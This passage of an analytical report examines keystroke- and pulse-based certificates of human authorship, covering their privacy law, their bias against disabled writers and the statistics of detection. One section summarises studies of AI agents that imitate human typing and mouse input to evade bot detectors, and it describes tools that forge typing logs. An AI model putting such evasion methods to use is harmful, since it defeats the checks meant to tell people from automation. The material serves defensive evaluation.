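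Other studies disagree about how accurately typing reveals disease. *High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement* reports an AUC of 0.97 to 1.00 for 103 people, from fewer than 400 words of typing. *Keystroke Biometrics as a Tool for the Early Diagnosis and Clinical Assessment* reports only 0.72 to 0.81 for newly diagnosed patients. A meta-analysis of 25 studies, *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, gives a pooled AUC of 0.85 for Parkinson's and 0.84 for Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment.

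Accuracy can drop outside the clinic. Iakovakis and colleagues cite an earlier method whose AUC was 0.83 when people typed in a clinic and 0.76 when they typed at home. At home it correctly identified 73% of patients and 69% of healthy people, according to *Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology to Measure Free-Living Symptom*.

A certificate issuer could not diagnose anyone with a test like this. If 100 of 10,000 writers had Parkinson's, and the test was as accurate as it was for the 253 self-reporting volunteers (76% of patients detected, 71% of healthy people cleared), it would flag 76 patients and 2,871 healthy writers. Arthritis, depression and grogginess after sleep also impair finger movements. But an insurer or employer could still act on a weak signal, and an issuer that kept a writer's logs for years could watch for gradual change.

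### Identity, emotion and heart rhythm

Typing data is more useful for identifying people than for diagnosing them. *TypeNet* (Acien et al., 2021) compared 50 key presses with five earlier samples and reported an equal error rate of 2.2% on physical keyboards. At that rate, a search through 100,000 stored profiles would produce about 2,200 false matches, so a short anonymous log would not be enough to identify its author. In a class of 30 students, the expected number of false matches is below one, so anonymity would offer little protection.

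The evidence that typing reveals emotion is thinner. *Identifying Emotional States using Keystroke Dynamics*, a 2011 paper by Epp and colleagues, reports 77% to 88% accuracy for only six of 15 emotional states, including nervousness and tiredness. Condrey gives that range for all 15. The classifiers predicted people's self-reported emotions, and a study of this kind does not show that an issuer could read a stranger's mood.

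A pulse recording can reveal heart disease, because some conditions make the heartbeat irregular. In *Contact-Free Screening of Atrial Fibrillation by a Smartphone* (2018), Yan and colleagues filmed the faces of 217 hospital patients. Their software detected 95% of those with atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, and correctly cleared 96% of the others. Writers at a desk are harder to measure than patients sitting still for a short recording, but a system that recorded writers' heartbeats throughout the working day would have many chances to detect an irregular rhythm.

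Condrey's March 2026 protocol draft is meant to limit what a typing log reveals. It requires software to round intervals to a precision of 5 milliseconds or coarser. Rounding to the nearest 5 milliseconds changes an interval by at most 2.5, while Condrey puts the variation between people at about 100, so averages over thousands of key presses would barely change. Condrey also expects checkers to discard the timings after use, but the writer has to trust them to do so.

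### When European law treats the data as sensitive

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of certain "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. These categories include health data and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. Condrey places typing patterns under Article 9 without qualification, but whether they belong there depends on the purpose for which they are used. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains in *Key data protection concepts* that under the equivalent British rules, typing style is biometric data only if specific technical processing makes it capable of identifying the typist. It becomes special category biometric data only if somebody uses it, or intends to use it, to identify the typist.

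| Use of a typing log | Status on the ICO's reading |
|---|---|
| Checking that the typing lies in a general human range | Usually personal data, but not special category |
| Comparing it with the author's earlier samples to confirm identity | Special category biometric data |
| Inferring a tremor or an illness | Special category health data |

An anonymous certificate would usually fall in the first row, and a named certificate based on typing rhythm in the second. Ordinary personal data still has legal protection. The ICO notes that the rules apply even to data that exists for a fraction of a second.

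The EU's Court of Justice has taken a broader view of health data. In its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* judgment, it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the seller cannot be sure that the customer is the patient. So a company that stored detailed typing logs could not safely assume that Article 9 was irrelevant, even if it had no plan to diagnose anybody.

The GDPR may change. A May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), contains a new exception for confirming a claimed identity. The person would need sole control of the biometric data or the means of verification, and the organisation could not have access to the decrypted data. The organisation would also have to choose the less intrusive of two equally effective methods. EU data protection authorities welcomed the exception on the condition of sole control, according to *EDPB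 and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council's press release *Digital rulebook* (21 October 2026) announced the member states' agreed position. The change was not yet law, because the member states still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

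The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban extends to hiring and admissions, and that the Dutch regulator also applies it to home working and online learning. The Act's definition of biometric data includes data that cannot identify anyone. The law firm Freshfields lists keystroke patterns among the data the definition covers.

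A test that classifies typing as composed or copied does not infer an emotion, and neither does one that detects fatigue, which the Act treats as a physical state. But software that supervises remote exams would probably break the law if it labelled a student as nervous from her typing. It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring intentions, such as an intention to cheat. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the question unsettled, while Freshfields reads the European Commission's guidelines as including intentions in the ban.

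If calmness counts as an emotion, the ban could also affect Pereira's LICET protocol, which checks that a person approving an AI agent's action is close to their own calm baseline. The Commission's guidelines limit the safety exception to protecting life and health, and exclude fraud prevention. A hospital might therefore be able to justify the check before changing a drug dose, but a bank could hardly justify it before a transfer.

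Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but "high-risk", which brings additional duties. AI that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests is also high-risk. These duties apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

### Illinois law and regulators' decisions

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to obtain written consent before they collect biometric identifiers, and lets people sue for violations. It defines those identifiers as retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. The definition does not include typing rhythm or pulse. A certificate system would be more likely to fall under the Act if it scanned the author's face or made a voiceprint.

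The Act has also given students limited protection against exam software. In *Duerr v. Bradley University* (2022), a federal court dismissed a suit by students over a remote proctoring system because the Act exempts financial institutions subject to a federal law, and that law covers universities that offer student loans. Italy's data protection authority, by contrast, fined Bocconi University €200,000 in 2021 over its proctoring software, finding that the university had no valid legal basis for processing students' biometric data.

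A regulator can also act when the data are not biometric under Article 9. In 2022, the Hungarian authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded voices. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data. The authority nevertheless stressed that employees are in a weak position to object.

Worldcoin, later renamed World, scans people's irises to issue proof of personhood, a credential showing that its holder is a unique human. The scan is meant to stop anyone from obtaining two credentials. Spain's regulator ordered a temporary stop to the scanning in March 2024, and Bavaria's ordered the deletion of some iris data that December. The company appealed the Bavarian decision, arguing that its cryptography made the data anonymous. A certificate of authorship doesn't need a unique credential for each person, so it can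 avoid some of this intrusion.

### A proof that hides the typing

Condrey's zero-knowledge system addresses privacy by keeping the typing data on the author's computer and sending the checker only a proof about them. At each 30-second checkpoint, the software:

1. calculates 12 features of the typing, such as the entropy of the intervals
2. commits to the features, which fixes their values without revealing them
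3. proves that each value lies within three standard deviations of the population average
4. proves that the checkpoints are in order and far enough apart, that sampled steps of the delay computation are correct, and that the record belongs to this document
5. sends the proof, which the checker accepts or rejects

A commitment to a feature value f has the form

C = gᶠ · hʳ

where g and h are public numbers, r is a random number that the author keeps secret, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit. Take g = 2 and h = 3, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If f = 5 and r = 4, then 2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2,592, which leaves a remainder of 16. If f = 7 and r = 1, then 2⁷ × 3¹ = 384, which also leaves 16. A checker who sees 16 therefore cannot tell whether the value was 5 or 7. In the real system the numbers are so large that the author cannot find a second matching pair, and so cannot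 change the value afterwards.

For the range proof, suppose the average interval must be between 80 and 320 milliseconds and the writer's is 150. The differences from the two limits are 70 and 170. The software proves, without revealing the digits, that both differences fit into a fixed number of binary digits. If the average were 60, the first difference would be −20, which wraps around to a number too large to fit.

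Condrey reports that proving a one-hour session took 23.4 seconds on an Apple M3 computer and about 70 seconds on an older Intel machine. Each proof is 256 bytes and takes 8.2 milliseconds to check. With one proof per checkpoint, an hour of writing produces 120 proofs, which total about 30 kilobytes and take about a second to check.

A separate method, differential privacy, protects the people whose typing supplied the population ranges. It adds random noise to the published averages so nobody can tell whether a particular person's data went into them. A smaller value of a setting called ε means more noise. In simulations, the system classified 97.1% of sessions correctly with no privacy protection and 96.8% with the proofs alone. Accuracy fell to 94.2% with noise at ε = 1 and to 89.7% at ε = 0.1.

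The loss at ε = 1 is surprisingly large. Condrey calculates elsewhere in the paper that with 10,000 contributors, noise of 0.21 milliseconds would be enough and would lower accuracy by less than 0.3%. The required noise grows as the number of contributors shrinks, and the simulation drew partly on a collection that, by Condrey's count, came from 143 people. With 143 contributors, the noise would be about 15 milliseconds (0.21 × 10,000 ÷ 143), which may explain the large loss. If so, a large deployment would lose less accuracy than the simulation suggests.

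### What the proof does not protect

The checker still learns the claimed duration of the session and whether each checkpoint passed. The revision test, the system's main defence against copy typing, runs outside the proof and requires the author to disclose statistics about the edits. The proof also hides nothing from the computer that creates it, so an employer or university that manages the laptop may be able to use its software to read every key press.

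Hiding the data from the checker also doesn't stop the author's device from submitting fake data. The proof shows that the software had 12 numbers inside the permitted ranges, but not that anyone's typing produced them. A program could pick 12 average values, commit to them and create a valid proof without any key presses. The privacy features can also make faking harder to notice. A checker with raw logs might see that two essays have identical timings, but Condrey designed the proofs so that nobody can link two sessions.

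### Writers outside the expected range

The permitted ranges also determine which honest people the system refuses. Condrey expects each range to include 99.7% of the population. If the 12 features were independent, an honest writer would fall within all 12 ranges at about 97% of checkpoints (0.9973¹²). If results also varied independently between checkpoints, only about 2% of honest sessions would pass all 120. If instead everyone typed consistently, 97% of people would always pass and the same 3% would always fail. Real results would lie between these extremes, and most failures would be among people who type unusually.

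The timing ranges come from 168,000 people who copied short phrases, so they poorly represent someone who pauses for a minute to find a word. Condrey acknowledges that older adults, people with motor or visual impairments, and writers of non-Latin scripts are likely to fall at the edges of the ranges, but did not measure how often the system refuses them.

The Parkinson's research suggests how large the disparity could be. In the clinically examined group, the best of three measures flagged 51% of patients at a cutoff that flagged 10% of healthy people. A certification test that used the same measure and cutoff would refuse patients about five times as often as healthy people. Iakovakis and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.62 between age and estimated impairment in people who reported no Parkinson's, so healthy older writers could be at a disadvantage too.

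Wider ranges would reduce wrongful refusals but admit more forgeries. In Condrey's simulations, widening the limits from three to four standard deviations lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 91.5%. Condrey also suggests separate ranges for different languages, ages or devices. The checker would see each writer's group, so a separate range for people with tremor would reveal the tremor. Without one, a long run of failed checkpoints could still suggest it. Condrey proposes a trial with at least 200 writers, grouped by features such as age, device and native language. Disability is not among the listed groups, so the trial as described might not detect wrongful refusals of disabled writers.

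Adjusting the ranges cannot help the paralysed writer in Case 3, who produces no ordinary key intervals. An issuer would have to accept a different kind of evidence, such as answers to questions about the work, and the writer might have to disclose a disability to qualify.

People writing in Chinese often type a word's pronunciation and then choose the characters from a list. One key press can insert several characters, and a pause may mean the writer is reading the list. Roh and colleagues' detector worked on Korean because they trained it on Korean typing, and their results do not show how a detector trained on English would treat those students.

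Pulse tests have a different bias because melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs some of the light that carries the pulse signal. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Skin Tone and Gender on Non-Contact Photoplethysmography Measurements* (2020), Nowara and colleagues combined more than 400 videos of 73 people from three collections. Average performance dropped significantly for the darkest skin type, though the size of the drop depended on the method. The study measured heart-rate errors, not refusals, but a liveness test that required a clear pulse would probably refuse more people with dark skin.

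### From voluntary to expected

Condrey presents the protocol as an opt-in tool that lets students offer evidence of their work, and leaves institutions to decide whether to require it. In the zero-knowledge paper, Condrey instead assumes that institutions demand the evidence and treat refusal as a failed check.

Certificates can become compulsory in practice even if no rule requires them. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 students write their own essays and 100 use a model. At first, only a tenth of each group submits certificates, so not having one isn't evidence of using a model. Later, 95% of the honest students submit them, and half of the others get them by retyping the model's text. The students without certificates are now 45 honest and 50 dishonest ones, so a marker has some reason to suspect any of them. The honest 45 would include people who value their privacy and people whom the test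 refused.

Such pressure also weakens the legal case for collecting the data. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a student who expects to lose marks for refusing has little free choice.

Defenders reply that certificates protect honest writers from false accusations. Condrey cites a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which AI-text detectors misclassified over 61% of essays by non-native English writers. Detectors have improved greatly since then, and the best ones in the 2026 tests by Desai and colleagues flagged almost no human texts. Condrey's revision test wrongly rejected 4.1% of genuine writers. The samples differ, but an honest student now seems much more likely to fail that test than to be flagged by a good detector.

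The defenders' argument is stronger for people who use a model to polish their own drafts, because in Karr and colleagues' study Pangram flagged most of the abstracts that a model had only reworded. These writers may need to show their original draft. An ordinary version history can do that without recording a pulse or keystroke timing, and the writer can keep it private unless somebody questions the work.

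## Better forgeries, better detectors and the worth of a certificate

An error rate measures how well one test detects one set of forgeries, and both the test and the forgeries can improve. An issuer of certificates therefore needs to know how well the best possible test could detect a good forgery, and how much a certificate adds to the confidence a reader would already have that a person made the work.

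### A limit on every detector

Suppose 70% of real typing sessions and 50% of forged ones contain a pause of more than ten seconds. A rule that accepts only sessions with such a pause accepts 70% of the real sessions and 50% of the forged ones, a gap of 0.2. The total variation distance is the largest gap that any rule could achieve. It is 0 if real and forged sessions have identical distributions, and 1 if the distributions never overlap.

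This distance limits the accuracy of every detector. If a detector accepts a share r of real cases and a share f of forgeries, and the two are equally common, then

error = ½[(1 − r) + f] = ½[1 − (r − f)]

No rule can make r − f larger than the total variation distance, so the error is at least ½(1 − distance). This bound assumes equal numbers of genuine and forged cases. If only 1% of cases were forged, a detector that accepted everything would be wrong 1% of the time.

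Condrey's study of timing forgery puts the distance between human sessions and the neural network's forgeries at 0.275, measured on the coefficient of variation alone. No test that uses only this measure can have an average error below ½(1 − 0.275), or 36%. The study's thresholds come close to this limit. At a threshold of 0.80, the test rejects 16.3% of genuine sessions and accepts 59% of these forgeries, for an average error of 37.7%. For the simpler forgeries, which draw their intervals from a collection of human intervals, the distance is 0.805. This lowers the limit to 9.8%, and the same threshold gives an average error of 9.9%.

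In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues derived a similar limit for finished text. A detector's AUC cannot exceed ½ + d − d²/2, where d is the distance between human and model text, so a distance of 0.2 allows an AUC of at most 0.68. They estimated that this distance was shrinking as models improved, and concluded that detection would become harder.

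For ordinary model text, that has not happened so far. In 2026, the best detectors flagged almost no human text and missed 3% of model text, so the distance between the two was still about 0.97 or more for the texts tested. The limit is correct, but it does not predict how similar the two kinds of text will become. Developers train chatbots to be useful, and that training leaves traces that detectors can find.

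### What the limit leaves open

The limit holds for a fixed set of measurements, and a defender can add more. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) shows that the distance between two different distributions approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. If a detector misjudged about 36% of both genuine and forged sessions, and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 sessions by the same writer would be wrong about 7% of the time. But someone whose typing is unusual in one session will probably type unusually in the next, so the real gain would be smaller. Many authors also have only one work to certify.

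A defender can also keep some measurements secret or change them, because a forger can deliberately match only the measurements they know about. Secrecy harms honest writers, who cannot challenge a refusal without knowing the reason. Condrey prefers open rules that change. The zero-knowledge paper recommends updating the population ranges every quarter, replacing the cryptographic test every year, and keeping a public register of versions that forgers have broken. Checkers would accept several versions during each transition, so a forgery that worked against the old version would keep working for a while.

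Trusted sensors, such as a keyboard that signs its own key presses, also limit which measurements a forger can fake.

### Agents that imitate human input

Research on AI agents that browse the web gives some idea of how long retraining keeps a detector effective. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded seven agents and 56 students as they booked flights, shopped and posted in forums on a test website. Some agents pasted their text all at once or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A detector trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movement identified all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught one. Wang and colleagues warned that later agents might behave more like people.

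In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that sort visitors into humans and bots. Three of the four types misclassified 30% to 39% of AI agents as humans. After the team retrained the detectors with agents as a third category, the detectors missed none, even when the agents replayed recorded human mouse movements.

The retrained detectors were recognising traces of the automation software, though, so the result may not hold for agents that control a computer by other means. The human recordings also came from people solving picture puzzles, while the agents filled in forms and read web pages. Part of the perfect score may therefore reflect where the recordings came from, as with some of the pulse detectors.

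By November 2026, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) had found in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that a detector trained on the newest imitated typing reached an AUC of only 0.68, compared with at least 0.998 for older imitations. A detector trained only on older imitations did no better than guessing on the newest. Retraining therefore recovers some accuracy, but a new method can go undetected until defenders have examples of it. The delays between an agent's actions still differed from a person's, so defenders can measure those too.

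Defenders also have to decide whether false alarms or missed forgeries matter more. *Humanly* reports that its typing detector could tell automated typing by an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from typing by hand. The detector uses a cautious threshold because a false alarm casts suspicion on an honest writer.

A website can retest a visitor with a better detector, but a certificate printed in a book stays there after forgers have defeated the test behind it. The issuer could run old recordings through an improved detector only if it had kept them, and the designs that best protect privacy never give it the recordings. At a minimum, a certificate would need to show its date and the version of the test, so that readers could discount it if that test were later defeated.

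### Copy typing does not need a better generator

Retraining detectors on forged input does nothing to stop copy typing, because the typing is real. A more capable model changes only the words that the student copies. A student who copied a human ghostwriter's essay twenty years ago would have produced much the same kind of typing log.

The limit depends on the distance between composing and copying, which in turn depends on how people behave. Condrey sets the distance at zero by assuming that both produce the same timing, but the typing experiments contradict that assumption. The limit can also be used to estimate the distance from a classifier's error rate. Crossley and colleagues' classifier was wrong about 1% of essays, so the distance in their data must have been about 0.98 if half of those essays were copies. However, their copyists had no reason to hide what they were doing. A copyist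 who acted out pauses and false starts would reduce the distance, with or without a model to suggest where to hesitate and what to delete.

### Five kinds of forger

Condrey's zero-knowledge system has to withstand forgers who know how it works. The paper defines and simulates five classes of them. The basic system checks that 12 typing features lie within human ranges at each 30-second checkpoint. The stricter version also checks whether the 12 values fit together as a person's would and whether they change between checkpoints in a human way. The table gives the paper's acceptance rates for one checkpoint and for a one-hour session of 120 checkpoints.

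| What the forger does | Basic, one checkpoint | Basic, session | Stricter, one checkpoint | Stricter, session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks random values within the ranges | 94.2% | Under 10⁻³ | 68% | Under 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Matches the population's averages, variation and changes over time | 96.8% | Under 10⁻¹ | 74% | Under 10⁻¹² |
| Moves any failing value to the edge of its range | About 100% | About 100% | 71% | Under 10⁻¹⁴ |
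| Knows every check and optimises against all of them | About 100% | About 100% | 67.1% | Under 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Learns from repeated attempts which values pass | About 100% | About 100% | 69% | Under 10⁻¹⁵ |

Condrey acknowledges that the basic system fails against the last three forgers. The paper's case therefore depends on the stricter version, which Condrey says accepts fewer than one forged session in a trillion.

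Some of the underlying rates are doubtful. The first forger picks only values inside the permitted ranges, so all of them should pass the basic check, but the paper reports that 94.2% do. Elsewhere, it gives the rate for random values as 5.8%. In the stricter version, the forger who knows every check passes less often than the one who only matches the population. The better-informed forger could use the other's method, so the simulated attack was probably not a good test of the new checks. Condrey recommends that an independent team carry out this attack, because a system's designer may simulate only attacks that the system can stop.

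### Multiplying over 120 checkpoints

The paper gets the trillion by multiplying the chances of passing each checkpoint, because it assumes a session is accepted only if every checkpoint passes. It counts the 120 checkpoints as 96 "effective" ones, since neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. A forger with a 74% chance at each would then pass the session with probability 0.74⁹⁶, or about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

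The same rule applies to honest writers. If features and checkpoints are independent, as in the previous section's calculation, an honest writer passes each checkpoint with probability 0.968 but passes all 120 only about 2% of the time, or about 4% with 96 effective checkpoints. The paper also uses 0.968 for the second forger in the table, so under the basic system that forger and an honest writer would have the same chance of a certificate. The paper reports only the forger's chance.

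Another of the paper's calculations has the same flaw. The paper raises an equal error rate of 32.9% to the power of 120 and concludes that forgers would succeed less than once in 10⁵⁸ sessions. But at an equal error rate, the test also rejects 32.9% of genuine checkpoints. By the same arithmetic, a genuine session would pass all 120 checkpoints with probability 0.671¹²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

The all-or-nothing rule does not fit the paper's accuracy figures either. Condrey reports 94.2% accuracy per session, averaged over genuine and forged sessions. A test that refused 98% of genuine sessions could reach at most 51%, even if it stopped every forgery. The simulation must have used a different rule or had genuine writers who passed much more consistently. The all-or-nothing rule would accept 95% of genuine sessions only if genuine writers passed 99.96% of checkpoints, assuming the checkpoints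 are independent. Yet Condrey would consider the population ranges a failure only if genuine writers failed more than 10% of checkpoints. At a 10% failure rate, the rule would accept about three genuine sessions in a million.

Checkpoints are not independent for either an honest writer or a forger. Somebody who types normally at ten o'clock will probably do so at eleven, and accounting for this would raise the 2% considerably. A program that produces acceptable values once can usually do so again, and because the ranges are public, it can test its values before submitting them. The trillion depends on treating checkpoints as independent, which Condrey's paper describes as a heuristic.

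A more forgiving rule would make better use of repeated checks. Suppose the system required 108 of the 120 checkpoints to pass, and suppose honest writers still passed 96.8% of them under the stricter tests, though the paper does not establish that they would. If the checkpoints were independent, more than 99.9% of honest sessions would succeed, while the forger with a 74% chance of passing each checkpoint would succeed in roughly one session in 100,000. This strong result would disappear if the forger's successes clustered.

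### What a certificate adds

How likely a certified essay is to be genuine depends on how common copying is, as well as on the test's error rates. Suppose that students submit 1,000 essays, of which they composed 800 and copied 200. Condrey's revision test wrongly refuses 4.1% of genuine writers and accepts 6.3% of copyists. Those rates come from few writers and simulated copyists, but they are enough to illustrate the calculation.

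| | Certified | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 800 composed essays | 767 | 33 |
| 200 copied essays | 13 | 187 |

Of the 780 certified essays, 767, or 98%, are genuine. Without the test, a reader would have given each essay an 80% chance of being genuine. Of the 220 refused essays, 33, or 15%, are by honest students, so a refusal alone is poor grounds for punishment.

The certificate's strength as evidence is the pass rate for honest writers divided by the pass rate for copyists, here 95.9 ÷ 6.3, or about 15. The certificate multiplies the odds that an essay is genuine by this number. Odds of 4 to 1 become about 61 to 1, a 98% probability that the essay is genuine. On a website where nine in ten submissions were copied, the same test would raise the odds from 1:9 to about 1.7:1, so only 63% of certified submissions would be genuine.

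Copyists will pass more than 6.3% of the time once they learn what the test measures. The next table keeps the 800 composed and 200 copied essays and changes only the copyists' pass rate.

| Copied essays that pass | Certified essays that are genuine | Refused essays that are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3% | 98% | 15% |
| 25% | 94% | 18% |
| 50% | 88% | 25% |
| 75% | 84% | 40% |
| 95.9% | 80% | 80% |

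In the last row, copyists pass as often as composers. A certificate then does not change the reader's 80% confidence that a student wrote the work, and four in five of the refused students are honest. The certificate loses value even if only some copyists improve. If one in five found a method that let them pass as often as composers, and the rest did not change, the pass rate among all copyists would be about 25%.

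The issuer might not notice, because it sees how many essays it refuses but not how many copied ones it accepts. Refusals fall from 220 to 41 between the first row and the last, which could equally mean that students had stopped copying.

If the test deters some students from copying, certificates become more reliable, but a refusal becomes weaker evidence of copying. Suppose 100 of the 200 copyists decide to write their own essays, and the other 100 still pass at a rate of 6.3%. About 99% of certified essays would then be genuine, but 28% of the students refused a certificate would be honest.

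### What forgery costs and gains

A cheat has a reason to try when the likely gain outweighs the effort and the risk of being caught. Typing out 500 words takes about ten minutes, or $2 of labour at $12 an hour. A spammer who earns a cent per post would lose money at that rate, but ten minutes of typing would hardly discourage a student who saves an evening's work.

If the issuer cannot trust the keyboard, a forger can use software and need not even pay someone to type. A free browser add-on in Google's Chrome Web Store types pasted text at a human pace, makes and corrects deliberate typing errors, and leaves a full version history. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, reports that such tools, along with those that reword model text, now beat the detectors. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes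 large technology companies and start-ups promoting such tools on social media. A trusted keyboard would force spammers to pay for human labour or a typing machine again, but students would lose only the convenience of automatic typing.

The issuer's largest cost is also human labour. Condrey estimates that computing costs less than a tenth of a cent per session, so 1,000 essays would cost under a dollar. But if a lecturer spent an hour with each of the 220 refused students, the hearings would take 220 hours.

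### Signed declarations

A signed declaration is meant to deter lying, not detect it. The Authors Guild, a professional organisation for writers in the United States, licenses a "Human Authored" mark for books. Authors sign an agreement that a generative model wrote no more than a trivial amount of the text. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, the Guild does not vet the books because it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated material. That view of the tests is too pessimistic for unaltered model text, but fair for text that a person has edited or disguised.

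The Guild opened the scheme to non-members in March 2026. Non-members pay $10 per title and verify their identity through an outside company. The Guild also limits how many new titles an author can register each year and keeps a public database where readers can look up a book. Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* reports that more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by then. It also describes authors as submitting their work for third-party verification, but according to the Guild, the third party checks only their identity.

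Critics call this an honour system. The Guild replies that publishers already rely on authors' signed promises that a book is original, and that these promises have legal force. An author who lies breaches the licence, infringes the trademark and may be liable for consumer fraud. But the Guild expects enforcement costs that can easily reach six figures, and a $10 fee on all 5,000 titles would have raised only $50,000.

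The value of a declaration as evidence can be calculated in the same way as that of a test. If all 800 honest students sign one and 13 of the 200 copyists lie and sign too, 98% of the signed essays are genuine, as with the revision test. If 100 copyists lie, the figure is 89%. If all 200 do, it is 80%, the same as without a declaration. No study cited by the Guild measures how many authors would lie.

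A credible penalty could deter forgers as effectively as a sensor. A forger who retypes an 80,000-word novel at 50 words per minute spends about 27 hours, or $400 of labour at $15 an hour. A 2% chance of losing $20,000 in damages and sales has the same average cost, and honest authors don't have to record anything. But the penalty only works against a named person with something to lose, so it would be weak if certificates were anonymous. There must also be some way to discover lies, such as a text detector, an informant or a request for drafts.

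A declaration can cover matters that no sensor measures. The novelist in Case 2 can truthfully sign for a book that a secretary typed, and the paralysed writer in Case 3 can sign without passing a typing test. The Guild's rules are less clear for the writer in Case 5, who reworked a model's outline. The Guild's definition concerns only the text, which the writer composed, but according to its FAQ, using AI to develop plot and characters is outside the "spirit" of the mark.

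An issuer could also combine declarations with process records by asking everyone to sign and a random few to show their drafts. If it checked 5% of the 1,000 essays, 50 students would have to show their drafts and the other 950 could keep theirs private. About ten of the 50 would be copyists, and each copyist would have a one-in-twenty chance of having to produce a convincing draft history.
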